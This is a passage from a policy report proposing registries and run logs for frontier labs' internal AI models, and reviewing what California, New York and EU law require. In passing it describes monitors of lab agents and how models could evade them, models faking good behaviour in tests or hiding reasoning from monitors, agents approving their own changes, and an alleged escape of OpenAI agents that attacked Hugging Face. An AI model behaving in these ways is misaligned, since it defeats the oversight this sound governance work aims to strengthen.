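The entries so far describe model files, but staff and agents use systems that combine a model with standing instructions (the system prompt), tools, filters and a program that gives the model tasks and carries out its commands. The same file can be used to answer questions in a chat window and to edit training code, and the registry's fields about the weights would be identical for both uses.

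The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also distinguishes a model from the system around it, listing 13 fields for the model and nine for the system. The system fields include the system's components, its version, the date of its last update, and how data flows between its parts and to outside services. The group's examples of data flow include the protocols through which several agents communicate.

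A registry could give each standing configuration its own entry, which would list the model's hash, the prompt, the tools and their permissions, the active filters and the version of the controlling program. The developer can also hash the prompt and the program, since both are files. If staff ran each of 16 model files in three configurations, there would be 48 combinations to record. Each configuration's entry could link to the model's entry instead of repeating its description.

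The main difficulty would be keeping the registered configurations up to date. An engineer can rewrite a prompt in a minute, and an agent that delegates work writes new instructions for every helper it starts. Nobody could register all of these by hand, and a list that included them would be useless to read. It makes sense to register only configurations that persist or that several people share, and to leave one-off instructions to the logs. A developer could abuse this limit by using a harmless registered prompt and putting everything important in the one-off instructions. Permissions are harder to disguise this way because the software has to grant them before the model can use them, so the registry should record them most carefully.

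### When a change needs a new entry

Any change to a model's weights changes the hash, so the new file gets a new entry without anyone judging whether the change was important. The update rule must still specify when the developer has to test the model again, rewrite its description or notify someone outside the company. According to Kwon and Casper, existing laws largely leave this open or, as in the EU, leave it to the developer's own view of what is "material".

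The 20% rule from McKernon and colleagues is the most specific proposal. Because its baseline can rise with every version, 14 successive increases of 19% would multiply the compute more than elevenfold without triggering a full filing. An easy fix is for the developer to compare each version with the last one it fully described. The second 19% step would then bring the increase to 42% and trigger a filing.

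A fixed baseline doesn't catch changes that barely affect the measures. In the example, each branch adds 2% to the compute, so none of the 36 models would come near the threshold. McKernon and colleagues observe that later training uses little compute relative to its effect, and cite the fine-tuning that turned GPT-3 from a program that continued text into the conversational ChatGPT. Better methods cause a similar problem. The report cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, and therefore would require a new family after two years. At that rate, a developer could by then have made gains equivalent to six to eight times the compute at constant size.

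Capability tests would be a more direct trigger for a full filing, if reliable ones existed. For dangerous skills, the report proposes requiring a full filing when a score rises by 20% or passes a set level such as 80%. If the 20% rise is relative, the successor to a model that scores 85% could not meet that trigger, because it would have to score 102%.

Charnock and colleagues add a time limit by proposing that developers report benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The limit catches slow drift whatever its cause, but 90 days is too long for it to work alone. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was used internally for six weeks before its announcement, less than half that interval. The proposal also relies on the developer to recognise when an update is major.

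A workable rule would probably also have to list kinds of change that always require retesting, however small: removing refusals, lifting a filter, giving a model write access to training code, or letting it run longer without review. The developer would also retest after a 20% rise from the fixed baseline, and at least every 90 days. Engineers who change permissions daily would then face constant retesting and would soon press for exceptions. A lighter version could require a full test only when a model gets a permission that no tested relative has had.

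### What existing tools and standards record

Much of the software for the first fields already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signature file contains a hash for every file in the model and one signature over the whole list. The format works for models of any size and for companies that manage their own keys, so a developer could use it on models it keeps internal.

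The signing format has a place for notes, but the 2025 announcement left support for it for later, along with fields for the training data, model version and hardware. The documentation for the matching program, *model-signing 1.1.1*, likewise describes a list of file paths and hashes, with information from model cards (short public descriptions of a model) to be added later. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a company signs individual models. At the second, it also links each signature to those of the model's ancestors. At the third, it adds structured records that software can check against company policy. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which puts it at least at the first level. A registry needs the second level for reliable lineage and the third for most of its other fields.

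A registry also has to link the separate records about a model. In the project's issue tracker, a contributor called ralphbean lists three records that might accompany a model: its signature, an account of how it was built, and a bill of materials. The contributor asks whether the signature should cover the hashes of the other two. For a registry it should, or at least some signature should cover all three. Otherwise a developer could replace the account of how the model was built, and the model's signature would still be valid.

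The bill of materials contains more of the information an auditor wants. CycloneDX, a format for such lists from the software security group OWASP, has a version for machine learning. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* notes that CycloneDX is now the Ecma standard ECMA-424. The G7 guidelines are voluntary but set out the contents in more detail. The table compares them with the OpenSSF format.

| Registry field | OpenSSF signature format | G7 bill of materials |
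|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | For every file | Yes, with the method used |
| Signature | Over the whole list of files | By whoever wrote the document |
| Time of creation | No field | Latest update or release date |
| Lineage | No field | Text description; link to the component it derives from |
| Training compute | No field | No field |
| Evaluations | No field | Security metrics; description of capabilities and limits |
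| Status and retirement | No field | No field |
| Prompts and tools | No field | Tools as components; no field for prompts |

Both serve people who receive a model and want to know what is in it. These people have little reason to ask how much compute the model took or whether its producer has stopped using it. The G7 group also lets anyone writing a bill of materials enter "unknown" for a hash if they have no access to the file. That is reasonable for a customer describing someone else's model, but a developer describing its own model should not have that option.

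The G7 group also considered a field for a system's level of autonomy. It thought this information could help in assessing the damage from a compromised system, particularly an agent, but left the field out and noted that countries might address autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. A developer could therefore complete every field in the bill of materials for a model that runs experiments overnight without recording that it runs unsupervised.

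## Recording access and use, including use as automated researchers

The second half of a registry entry has to record who may start the model, what the model may change and how long it works before a person looks at the results.

### Who can reach the model, and what the model can reach

Delaney and colleagues separate access to a model into three tiers. Inference access lets a person send the model requests and read its answers. Fine-tuning access lets them create new variants, perhaps one that doesn't refuse requests. Weights access lets them copy the model file and run it outside the company's monitoring. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report the rules for granting each tier and roughly how many employees and contractors hold it. They also want a separate count for models with reduced safety filters, and they include retired models that are still highly capable in the weights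 tier.

A registry could record each grant of access to a model's weights, with the person or team, the tier, the approver, the start date and the expiry date, rather than only the number of people with access. If an auditor knows only that 30 people had access on both 31 March and 30 June, they can't tell whether these were the same people, or whether a contractor had access for six weeks in between. Access without an expiry date tends to outlast the project that justified it, because no one is responsible for removing it.

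The registry also has to cover software agents, which are programs in which a model works on a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as editing files or launching jobs. Delaney and colleagues ask whether models can run commands or change code, with what privileges, and whether they can raise their own level of access without a person's consent. For an automated researcher, a model that does AI research or engineering with little human steering, the most important permissions are those over code, training runs and weights. Reading the training code is much less dangerous than merging changes into it, so the registry should list the two separately. It should also list permission to start a fine-tuning job, since an agent with that permission can produce an altered model without opening the weights file.

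If an agent works under an employee's login, the access records will attribute its activity to that employee. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the person responsible for it. If an agent starts helper agents, their records should name the agent that started them, and they should get no permissions that it lacks.

A list of everyone who can copy the weights would help a spy decide whom to approach. Delaney and colleagues propose putting such details in a confidential annex for regulators, separate from the material on AI misbehaviour, which is easier to summarise in public. An auditor who can read the annex would lose no information.

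### Describing the work

A use record needs to include at least the task, the model's degree of autonomy, the systems it touched and the share of its changes that a person reviewed. "Coding" is too broad a task description because it covers both writing a script that draws charts and changing the program that scores a model's answers in training. Delaney and colleagues pay particular attention to AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, such as signing off on a training run, allocating computing power or approving a deployment. If a manager bases such a decision on a memo that a model drafted, the model is involved in the decision, even though the manager signs it.

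Charnock and colleagues would measure autonomy by how long a model generally works without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days). This time is easy to log but can mislead, because an agent that issues one command and waits eight hours for a job to finish would rate as more autonomous than an agent that rewrites 40 files in ten minutes. Recording the number of actions as well would distinguish these cases.

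They also ask what proportion of changes to the frontier training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods. Even within the pipeline, an average can hide a lack of review where it matters most. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in a month, and people review all 950 changes to documentation and test scripts but none of the 50 changes to the code that selects training data. The developer could truthfully report that people reviewed 95% of changes. The registry should therefore give the share reviewed for each system, not just an average.

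Keeping that share high is getting harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. A company in this position can hire more reviewers, spend less time on each change or have software do some of the reviewing. Shorter reviews would not lower the reported share, so the record should include how long reviewers took.

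Automated monitoring also needs its own field, because a developer could report 100% monitoring alongside almost any level of human review. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an online monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before it takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Another system examines the agents' transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 to people. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore sees about one transcript in every one to two million through this system. This figure doesn't measure all human review, since staff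 presumably also read much of the agents' finished work.

### What developers would disclose

Charnock and colleagues place access and use within a wider set of disclosures, which they divide into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research and coding; the share of internal computing for running models that goes to them; how far their abilities differ from those of public models |
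| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work unsteered; the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and for how well people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses; how it revises its practices; who has access |

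Developers have commercial reasons to resist disclosure. Describing where models help in training could give away a proprietary method or suggest a new use to a competitor. Figures on computing power could reveal strategy, and a visible shift towards internal use might push rivals to accelerate their own. Developers also have security reasons, since details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around it. Charnock and colleagues also consider the risk that a company that expects to publish its findings will stop examining its own practices closely.

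They propose that companies publish a high-level summary, redacted where necessary, and give the details confidentially to regulators and trusted evaluators. They think the public summary would go only slightly beyond what companies already disclose. OpenAI, for example, has said that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. The weakness is that, until the risks of disclosure are clearer, each company would decide what to publish and what to share confidentially.

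For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators private data and let them publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public has to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

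By contrast, OpenAI published a sensitive figure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its internal measure of how well its models predict text, although this gave competitors a clearer idea of its position. The post argues that shared safety measures are urgent enough to outweigh that concern. The two companies withheld and released different things, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that companies have some choice about whether to disclose commercially sensitive information.

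For developers unwilling to disclose everything in the table, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, the capability gap between internal and public models, the safety mitigations, and the share of training-pipeline changes that experts review. They give lower priority to the number of simultaneous internal deployments and how long each has been running. That makes sense for a public summary, because readers can't learn much about danger from a count alone. But these are basic facts for a registry. An auditor who doesn't know how many deployments there are can't tell whether the company's description of its safeguards applies to all of them.

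### How much of the research is automated

Good use records would also help show how much of a company's AI research its own models now do. So far the companies have mostly measured this themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed in September 2026 with figures on how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

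For the first of these, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, a model does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as the model "leading", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic rated its research and development work on this scale by examining internal records, including Slack messages.

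By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so more than 64% must have been at AL3.

One obvious weakness of the index is that chat messages record how people describe their work, so a researcher who spent two days correcting an agent's experiment may still write that Claude ran it. BusinessToday reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The result also depends on what counts as a task. Delaney and colleagues raise this problem about a similar measure, asking how to count and weight software tasks and how much human review a task can receive and still count as autonomous. If Claude led 26 minor tasks out of 100 and people made every important decision, the index could show the same 26% as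 if Claude had led a quarter of the important tasks. Still, the rise since February is large enough that a good deal of error would not account for it, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the questions' wording and level of detail, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

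METR's later assessment produced two very different numbers, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. From benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The numbers are compatible because staff compared themselves with a world without AI, while METR's baseline was a period when researchers already had AI help. METR's estimate is the stronger of the two, though it uses Anthropic's own version of a capability index and depends on data the company supplied.

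Such figures can be hard to interpret even with good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Its published measure of progress is log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. On the company's main test dataset, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. OpenAI took these measurements itself. They track model performance, and would be the same whether people or agents had found the improvements.

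Delaney and colleagues list several alternatives, some of them from earlier research on tracking automation:

- the fraction of software tasks a model can complete in the company's real codebase;
- the computing power spent on experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with those that people did;
- spending on running models for research, compared with researchers' salaries;
- the performance of people, AI and mixed teams on matched research tasks.

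Team comparisons would give the clearest evidence of what AI adds, but they take up researchers' time. The computing figure could come from use records if every job named the person or agent that designed it. Anthropic seems to record something like this, since it reported a separate figure for AI-driven research. It said safety work took about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research.

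### From models to agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This figure excludes agents on any other internal platforms, so it isn't a company-wide total. A list of models could cover all 30,000 agents in a few entries, or even one.

A model can stay unchanged for months, whereas an agent exists only while it works, and has its own task and permissions. Registering standing configurations, with their prompts and tools, narrows the gap but still describes kinds of agent. To find out what a particular agent did, an auditor needs a log with a record for each run:

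- the hash of the weights and the configuration that the platform loaded;
- the person responsible, and the agent that started the run if there was one;
- the permissions, and the grant they came from;
- the task, with start and end times;
- every file, dataset or checkpoint that the agent changed, with its new hash;
- the reviewer of each change, and the time of approval.

The hash connects the log to the list of models, so an auditor could start from a model and find its runs, or start from a suspicious change and find the model that made it. If each of 30,000 places on the platform held a new agent every hour, the log would grow by 720,000 runs a day, so it would have to remain a separate database, with a link from each registry entry. The platform should write the log, because an agent that wrote its own could leave things out. The auditor would then have to test whether the platform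 recorded every run.

### A chain from approval to successor

In a hypothetical case, a company's deployment committee approves Model A on 2 March for research on training data. The approval lasts until 30 June and requires a person to approve every change to the training code. Model A's registry entry includes the hash of the approved checkpoint. On 14 May, an agent running that checkpoint is assigned to improve the filter that removes duplicate documents from the training data. It works for nine hours and writes 900 lines of code. An engineer approves the change the next day. On 20 May, the company begins training Model B on data from the new filter, and Model B's lineage record lists the filter's version.

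With all five records, the auditor can follow the change from the committee's decision to the successor model. The table shows what would happen if one record were missing.

| Missing record | What the auditor could still confirm | What the auditor could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's approval | An engineer approved the change | That anyone had allowed Model A to do this work, or on what conditions |
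| Registry entry with the checkpoint's hash | The committee approved something called Model A | That the agent ran the approved version, and not a helpful-only one |
| Log of the agent's run | An engineer approved a change to the filter | That an AI wrote the change, so that the committee's condition applied |
| Engineer's review | Model A had permission for the task, and its change went into Model B's training | That any person approved the change |
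| Lineage of Model B | An engineer approved the change | That Model B's training used the approved version, or used the change at all |

An auditor can fairly easily notice a missing review, because the committee's condition calls for one, though the engineer may still have read the code and agreed to it in conversation. A missing run log is much harder to notice, because the change would appear under an employee's account with a colleague's approval, like any other work, and the auditor would have no obvious reason to ask whether a model was involved.

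The records also have to identify exactly what the engineer approved. If the review includes the hash of the change, the auditor can tell whether the agent altered a line afterwards. An agent that can use the engineer's login can approve its own work, so to show that a person gave approval, the system should require something the agent can't supply, such as a physical security key. The time taken is a rough clue to how carefully the engineer reviewed the change, since someone who approved 900 lines 40 seconds after opening them probably didn't read them.

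Code is easier to review than training data because a person can read all of it. Suppose the agent had instead written ten million training examples for Model B, and the engineer had checked 200 chosen at random. If one example in a thousand were harmful, the dataset would contain 10,000 harmful examples, but the engineer would have only about an 18% chance of finding even one. A record that a person reviewed the dataset would be misleading unless it also gave the sample size.

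Outside assessments can leave it unclear which checkpoint they cover, even when the company's own records are in order. METR's assessment refers to recent unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that Anthropic supplied these codenames and, as METR understands it, uses different ones internally. An auditor who later opened a registry at Anthropic couldn't tell from the codenames alone which entries the findings concerned. If the company gave METR a hash with each codename, the auditor could match the findings to the entries.

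## What the law requires developers to report about internal models

Officials have a legal right to very few of the records described so far. California, New York and the European Union all require developers to consider the risks of using their own models, but none requires a list of every model a company runs internally. California's law provides for summaries of risk, and New York's adds a list of developers. EU law provides for a list of the most powerful models, though it is doubtful whether a model that only its developer uses belongs on it.

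| Measure | Status | What it provides about internal models | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports | Summary of risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Main duties from 1 January 2027 | The same, plus registration of the company | List of developers; summary of risk |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Safety framework; incident reports; detailed reports if the model counts as on the market | List of the most powerful models, possibly excluding internal ones |
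| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Code, data and weights, on request | No list |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Outside assessment of safety controls | No list |
| 2023 executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Notice of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Notices about individual large models |

### California

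SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its heavier duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model that only tunes a social feed would therefore rarely matter under this law, even if it processes a lot of personal data.

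A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the developer's oversight. The developer must follow its framework, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for it. A developer can therefore comply by following a framework that requires very little.

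The developer also has to review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper, who analysed these laws as they stood in January 2026, found no definition of "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the length of time, the volume of work or how far the company relies on the results. Ten researchers running agents overnight may use a model more heavily than a thousand colleagues who each ask it one question a day. If a registry recorded dates and volume of use, an official could at least apply the same test to each model.

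The legal duty closest to a registry is in California, where large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", so a longer interval may be lawful. They don't have to include the underlying test results, and a developer could discuss its internal models as a group without naming each one.

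Even a quarterly summary can arrive late. Suppose Anthropic's summaries had been due on 15 February and 15 May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview entered internal use on 24 February, so the first summary to cover it would have reached the state more than five weeks after the model's public announcement.

The law also requires developers to publish a report before deploying a new frontier model. Kwon and Casper note that "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so purely internal use doesn't trigger this requirement. Giving selected partners access probably does. On that reading, the requirement would have applied to Mythos Preview in April, but not in the six weeks before.

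Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. They must state whether the incident involved internal use. The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and does only financial damage might fit neither description.

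Nobody independently checks the summaries. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. To enforce that rule, the state would have to learn what was happening inside the company. SB 53 therefore protects employees who report dangers if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. An infrastructure engineer who starts models may know best what is running, but may fall outside the protected group and have to rely on general whistleblower law.

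### New York

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, copies most of SB 53, including the summaries of internal-use risk and the undefined word "extensively". It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in it to match California's. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

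The main addition in New York's law is a government register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew the filing every two years. Registration was due to open in November 2026. Because the duty applies before development, a company can't avoid it by keeping its models private.

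The register won't show which internal models those companies run. A leak exposed at least 52 internal models at xAI, but xAI would file the same kind of statement as a company with only one.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. An auditor who wanted to cover internal models would still need a record of them.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to creating a government register of models. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk", or when they learn that it will. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of these models. Variants, such as a helpful-only version, would share the entry of the model they came from, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's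 later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that it generally does. Kwon and Casper rely on his analysis, which depends on the Act's distinction between an AI system and the general-purpose model within it.

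The argument that the Act covers internal use is fairly strong for systems. The Act applies to a company that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives its staff a working research agent in the EU seems to meet that definition. One exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but it ends once staff start using the system for real work. Another covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. On Pistillo's reading, this second exemption covers models built to study safety but not a system that speeds up the development of commercial models.

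The argument that the Act covers internal models depends on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The relevant provision mentions only placing a general-purpose model "on the market", which a company doesn't do by using its own model. But under the recital, a model should be treated as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal models would qualify, since they usually need tools and connections to company infrastructure before they can do useful work.

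The same recital also weakens the argument, because it excludes a developer's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as nobody's rights are affected. A model that summarises staff meetings probably falls under this exclusion. An automated researcher that writes training code for the next commercial model probably doesn't, because the company would struggle to argue that this work is inessential to its products. Many uses fall between these two. Recitals also don't create duties by themselves, though they help courts interpret a law.

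Location is also a problem because the Act's definition concerns own use in the EU. A model that only staff in San Francisco use, on American servers, may fall outside it until the developer offers the model or a product based on it in Europe. Pistillo's reading seems right for a European developer's internal systems, but it gives the Commission a weaker claim to authority over the American companies that matter most here.

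The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the Act, and binds only those that sign it. Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to describe in a Model Report how it has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This requirement is much closer to a registry's use record than anything in the American laws. But Kwon and Casper note that Model Reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, they expect the Commission to receive mainly the company's safety framework, which describes the company's procedures in general terms.

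That expectation is in tension with their use of Recital 97. If internal use in a working system counts as placing the model on the market, the developer should owe a full Model Report. If it doesn't, the argument for covering the model at all is weaker. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, cautious developers could file a report while others decide they don't have to.

Measure 7.6 requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains new tools or more computing power while running. The developer must act when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its safety justification is "materially undermined". Changes can therefore be reported within days, instead of months later in a quarterly American summary, but the developer decides which changes are material. The Code also requires signatories to manage risk throughout a model's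 life and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Those duties can apply before a model is released. For breaches of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law in force. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order and its reporting requirement in January 2025, and in the same year he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

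The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the Department of Energy deeper access than any of the laws above. Developers of advanced AI would have to provide code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply would be barred from deploying the model, but the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer that never intended to release the model would lose nothing. Kwon and Casper think such a developer could fail to comply for years without being detected, unless an employee spoke up.

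In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that voluntarily commits the companies to "robust internal controls". OpenAI treats the accord as covering internal models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the companies had agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, and it cited the accord when it gave four outside organisations access to checkpoints and unreleased models. But this is one signatory's account of a voluntary commitment, and OpenAI selected the assessors.

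### A standard for internal-use reports

SB 53 and RAISE let developers decide what goes into their summaries. Delaney and colleagues propose a voluntary standard meant to let developers use one report for both state laws and the EU Code. Its core is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that internal use of a model is acceptably safe.

The developer has to address two dangers separately: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, alters or steals a model. For each, the report covers means, motive and opportunity. Evidence about a model's means includes its scores in AI research and hacking, and whether it can hide its reasoning. Testers can probe its motive by giving it what looks like an unwatched chance to act against the company. For opportunity, the report describes the model's permissions and the fraction of known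 bad actions that the company's monitors catch.

Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, the first safety arguments to fail will be those that rely on a model lacking the means to cause harm. Controls that limit opportunity can also fail in unforeseen ways, particularly once a model is better at hacking than the controls' designers. In the long run, the researchers think safety will depend mostly on motive. But motive is hard to measure, and models sometimes fake good behaviour in tests.

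The standard requires more candour than the laws do. A developer would have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions, explain any evidence it left out, and describe its test methods fully enough for others to repeat them. A regulator with such a report could see why the company considered a model safe and might spot a weak step in its reasoning, which would be difficult with a short statutory summary.

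The reporting requirement covers an internal model only if it poses a higher risk than every model the developer has released. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or be trained in a way that makes bad motives harder to rule out, for instance because it reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Adding one tool or editing a system prompt doesn't normally trigger the requirement, but if such a change undermines the existing safety case, the developer must send an update within 14 days. Quarterly reports cover small changes that have added up.

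These limits save work, but the report covers much less than an inventory would. For example, a company's servers might load 16 model files, eight helpful-only and eight identical to those customers use. Only the helpful-only files fall within the report's scope, and if they are similar, the developer can report on the riskiest one and explain why the argument extends to the other seven. The regulator might therefore read about one file in detail without learning that there were 16.

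That may be enough to judge the worst risk if the company picked the right file, but the regulator can't check the choice without knowing what the company chose from. The scope test is also odd in that releasing a riskier model to the public raises the level of risk an internal model must reach before it needs a report. Delaney and colleagues partly correct for this by advising at least a brief report on any model above SB 53's compute threshold, whatever its relative risk.

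A report on one model can also fail to show which other models share its faults. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training may teach a model to keep suspicious reasoning out of the text that monitors read. A report on the most capable of the three could describe the incident fully, but a regulator would need lineage records to find every other internal model that inherited the problem.

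### Why regulators can't ask about unknown models

Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses in these laws to ideas taken from product regulation, in which a company develops something, tests it and then sells it. They identify three gaps.

One problem is scope ambiguity. When a model helps to build its successor, the company can describe the work as research even though it depends on the results every day. A law could avoid the argument over labels by covering models that do important work, reach sensitive infrastructure or run with reduced safeguards, but officials would still depend on the company to report these facts truthfully. The law could instead set a threshold for the total computing power used to run a model. That would be easier to verify, but it would treat a billion harmless requests as more serious than a few dangerous ones.

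Fixed compliance dates leave another gap, because a model that engineers fine-tune daily can change a lot between assessments. SB 53 and RAISE do require developers to publish their own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. An auditor could check a dated registry against those criteria for changes the company should have disclosed, though a company can write loose criteria.

The most important gap for a registry is that regulators may be unable to find out whether the law covers an internal model. Regulators normally establish that the law covers an activity before they demand information about it, assess the answer and enforce the rules. For an internal model, coverage may depend on the training compute, capabilities and use, and Kwon and Casper argue that regulators lack the power to demand these facts until they have established coverage. With no customers or outside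 researchers to raise an alarm, regulators may also have no reason to ask.

This circularity is a bigger problem for identifying models than for identifying developers. Regulators already know that OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models, and New York's registration should identify less famous companies. But an official can demand test results for a specific checkpoint only after learning that it exists. A demand covering every model the company runs would avoid this problem, but the official would need the legal power to make it and a way to check whether the response was complete.

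A required registry would meet the first of these needs, because the developer would have to record each model without being asked. Kwon and Casper don't propose a registry, but their suggestions include auditable logs of changes to a system, periodic inspection, and access to the evaluation data behind the confidential summaries. They also suggest stopping a company from releasing products until it shows that its internal use complies, which would put far more pressure on a commercial developer than a $1 million fine. Most of these sanctions depend on someone detecting a violation, and Kwon and Casper accept that insiders may be the only reliable source.

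### California's case against OpenAI

A current lawsuit shows how a state investigates internal models without a registry. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

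The suit rests on two general laws much older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes a claim for public nuisance and another for unfair competition, the latter based on misleading safety statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes for both claims but not SB 53. The state could use a breach of SB 53 to support the unfair competition claim, because unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, but Bonta's introduction to the complaint doesn't do so.

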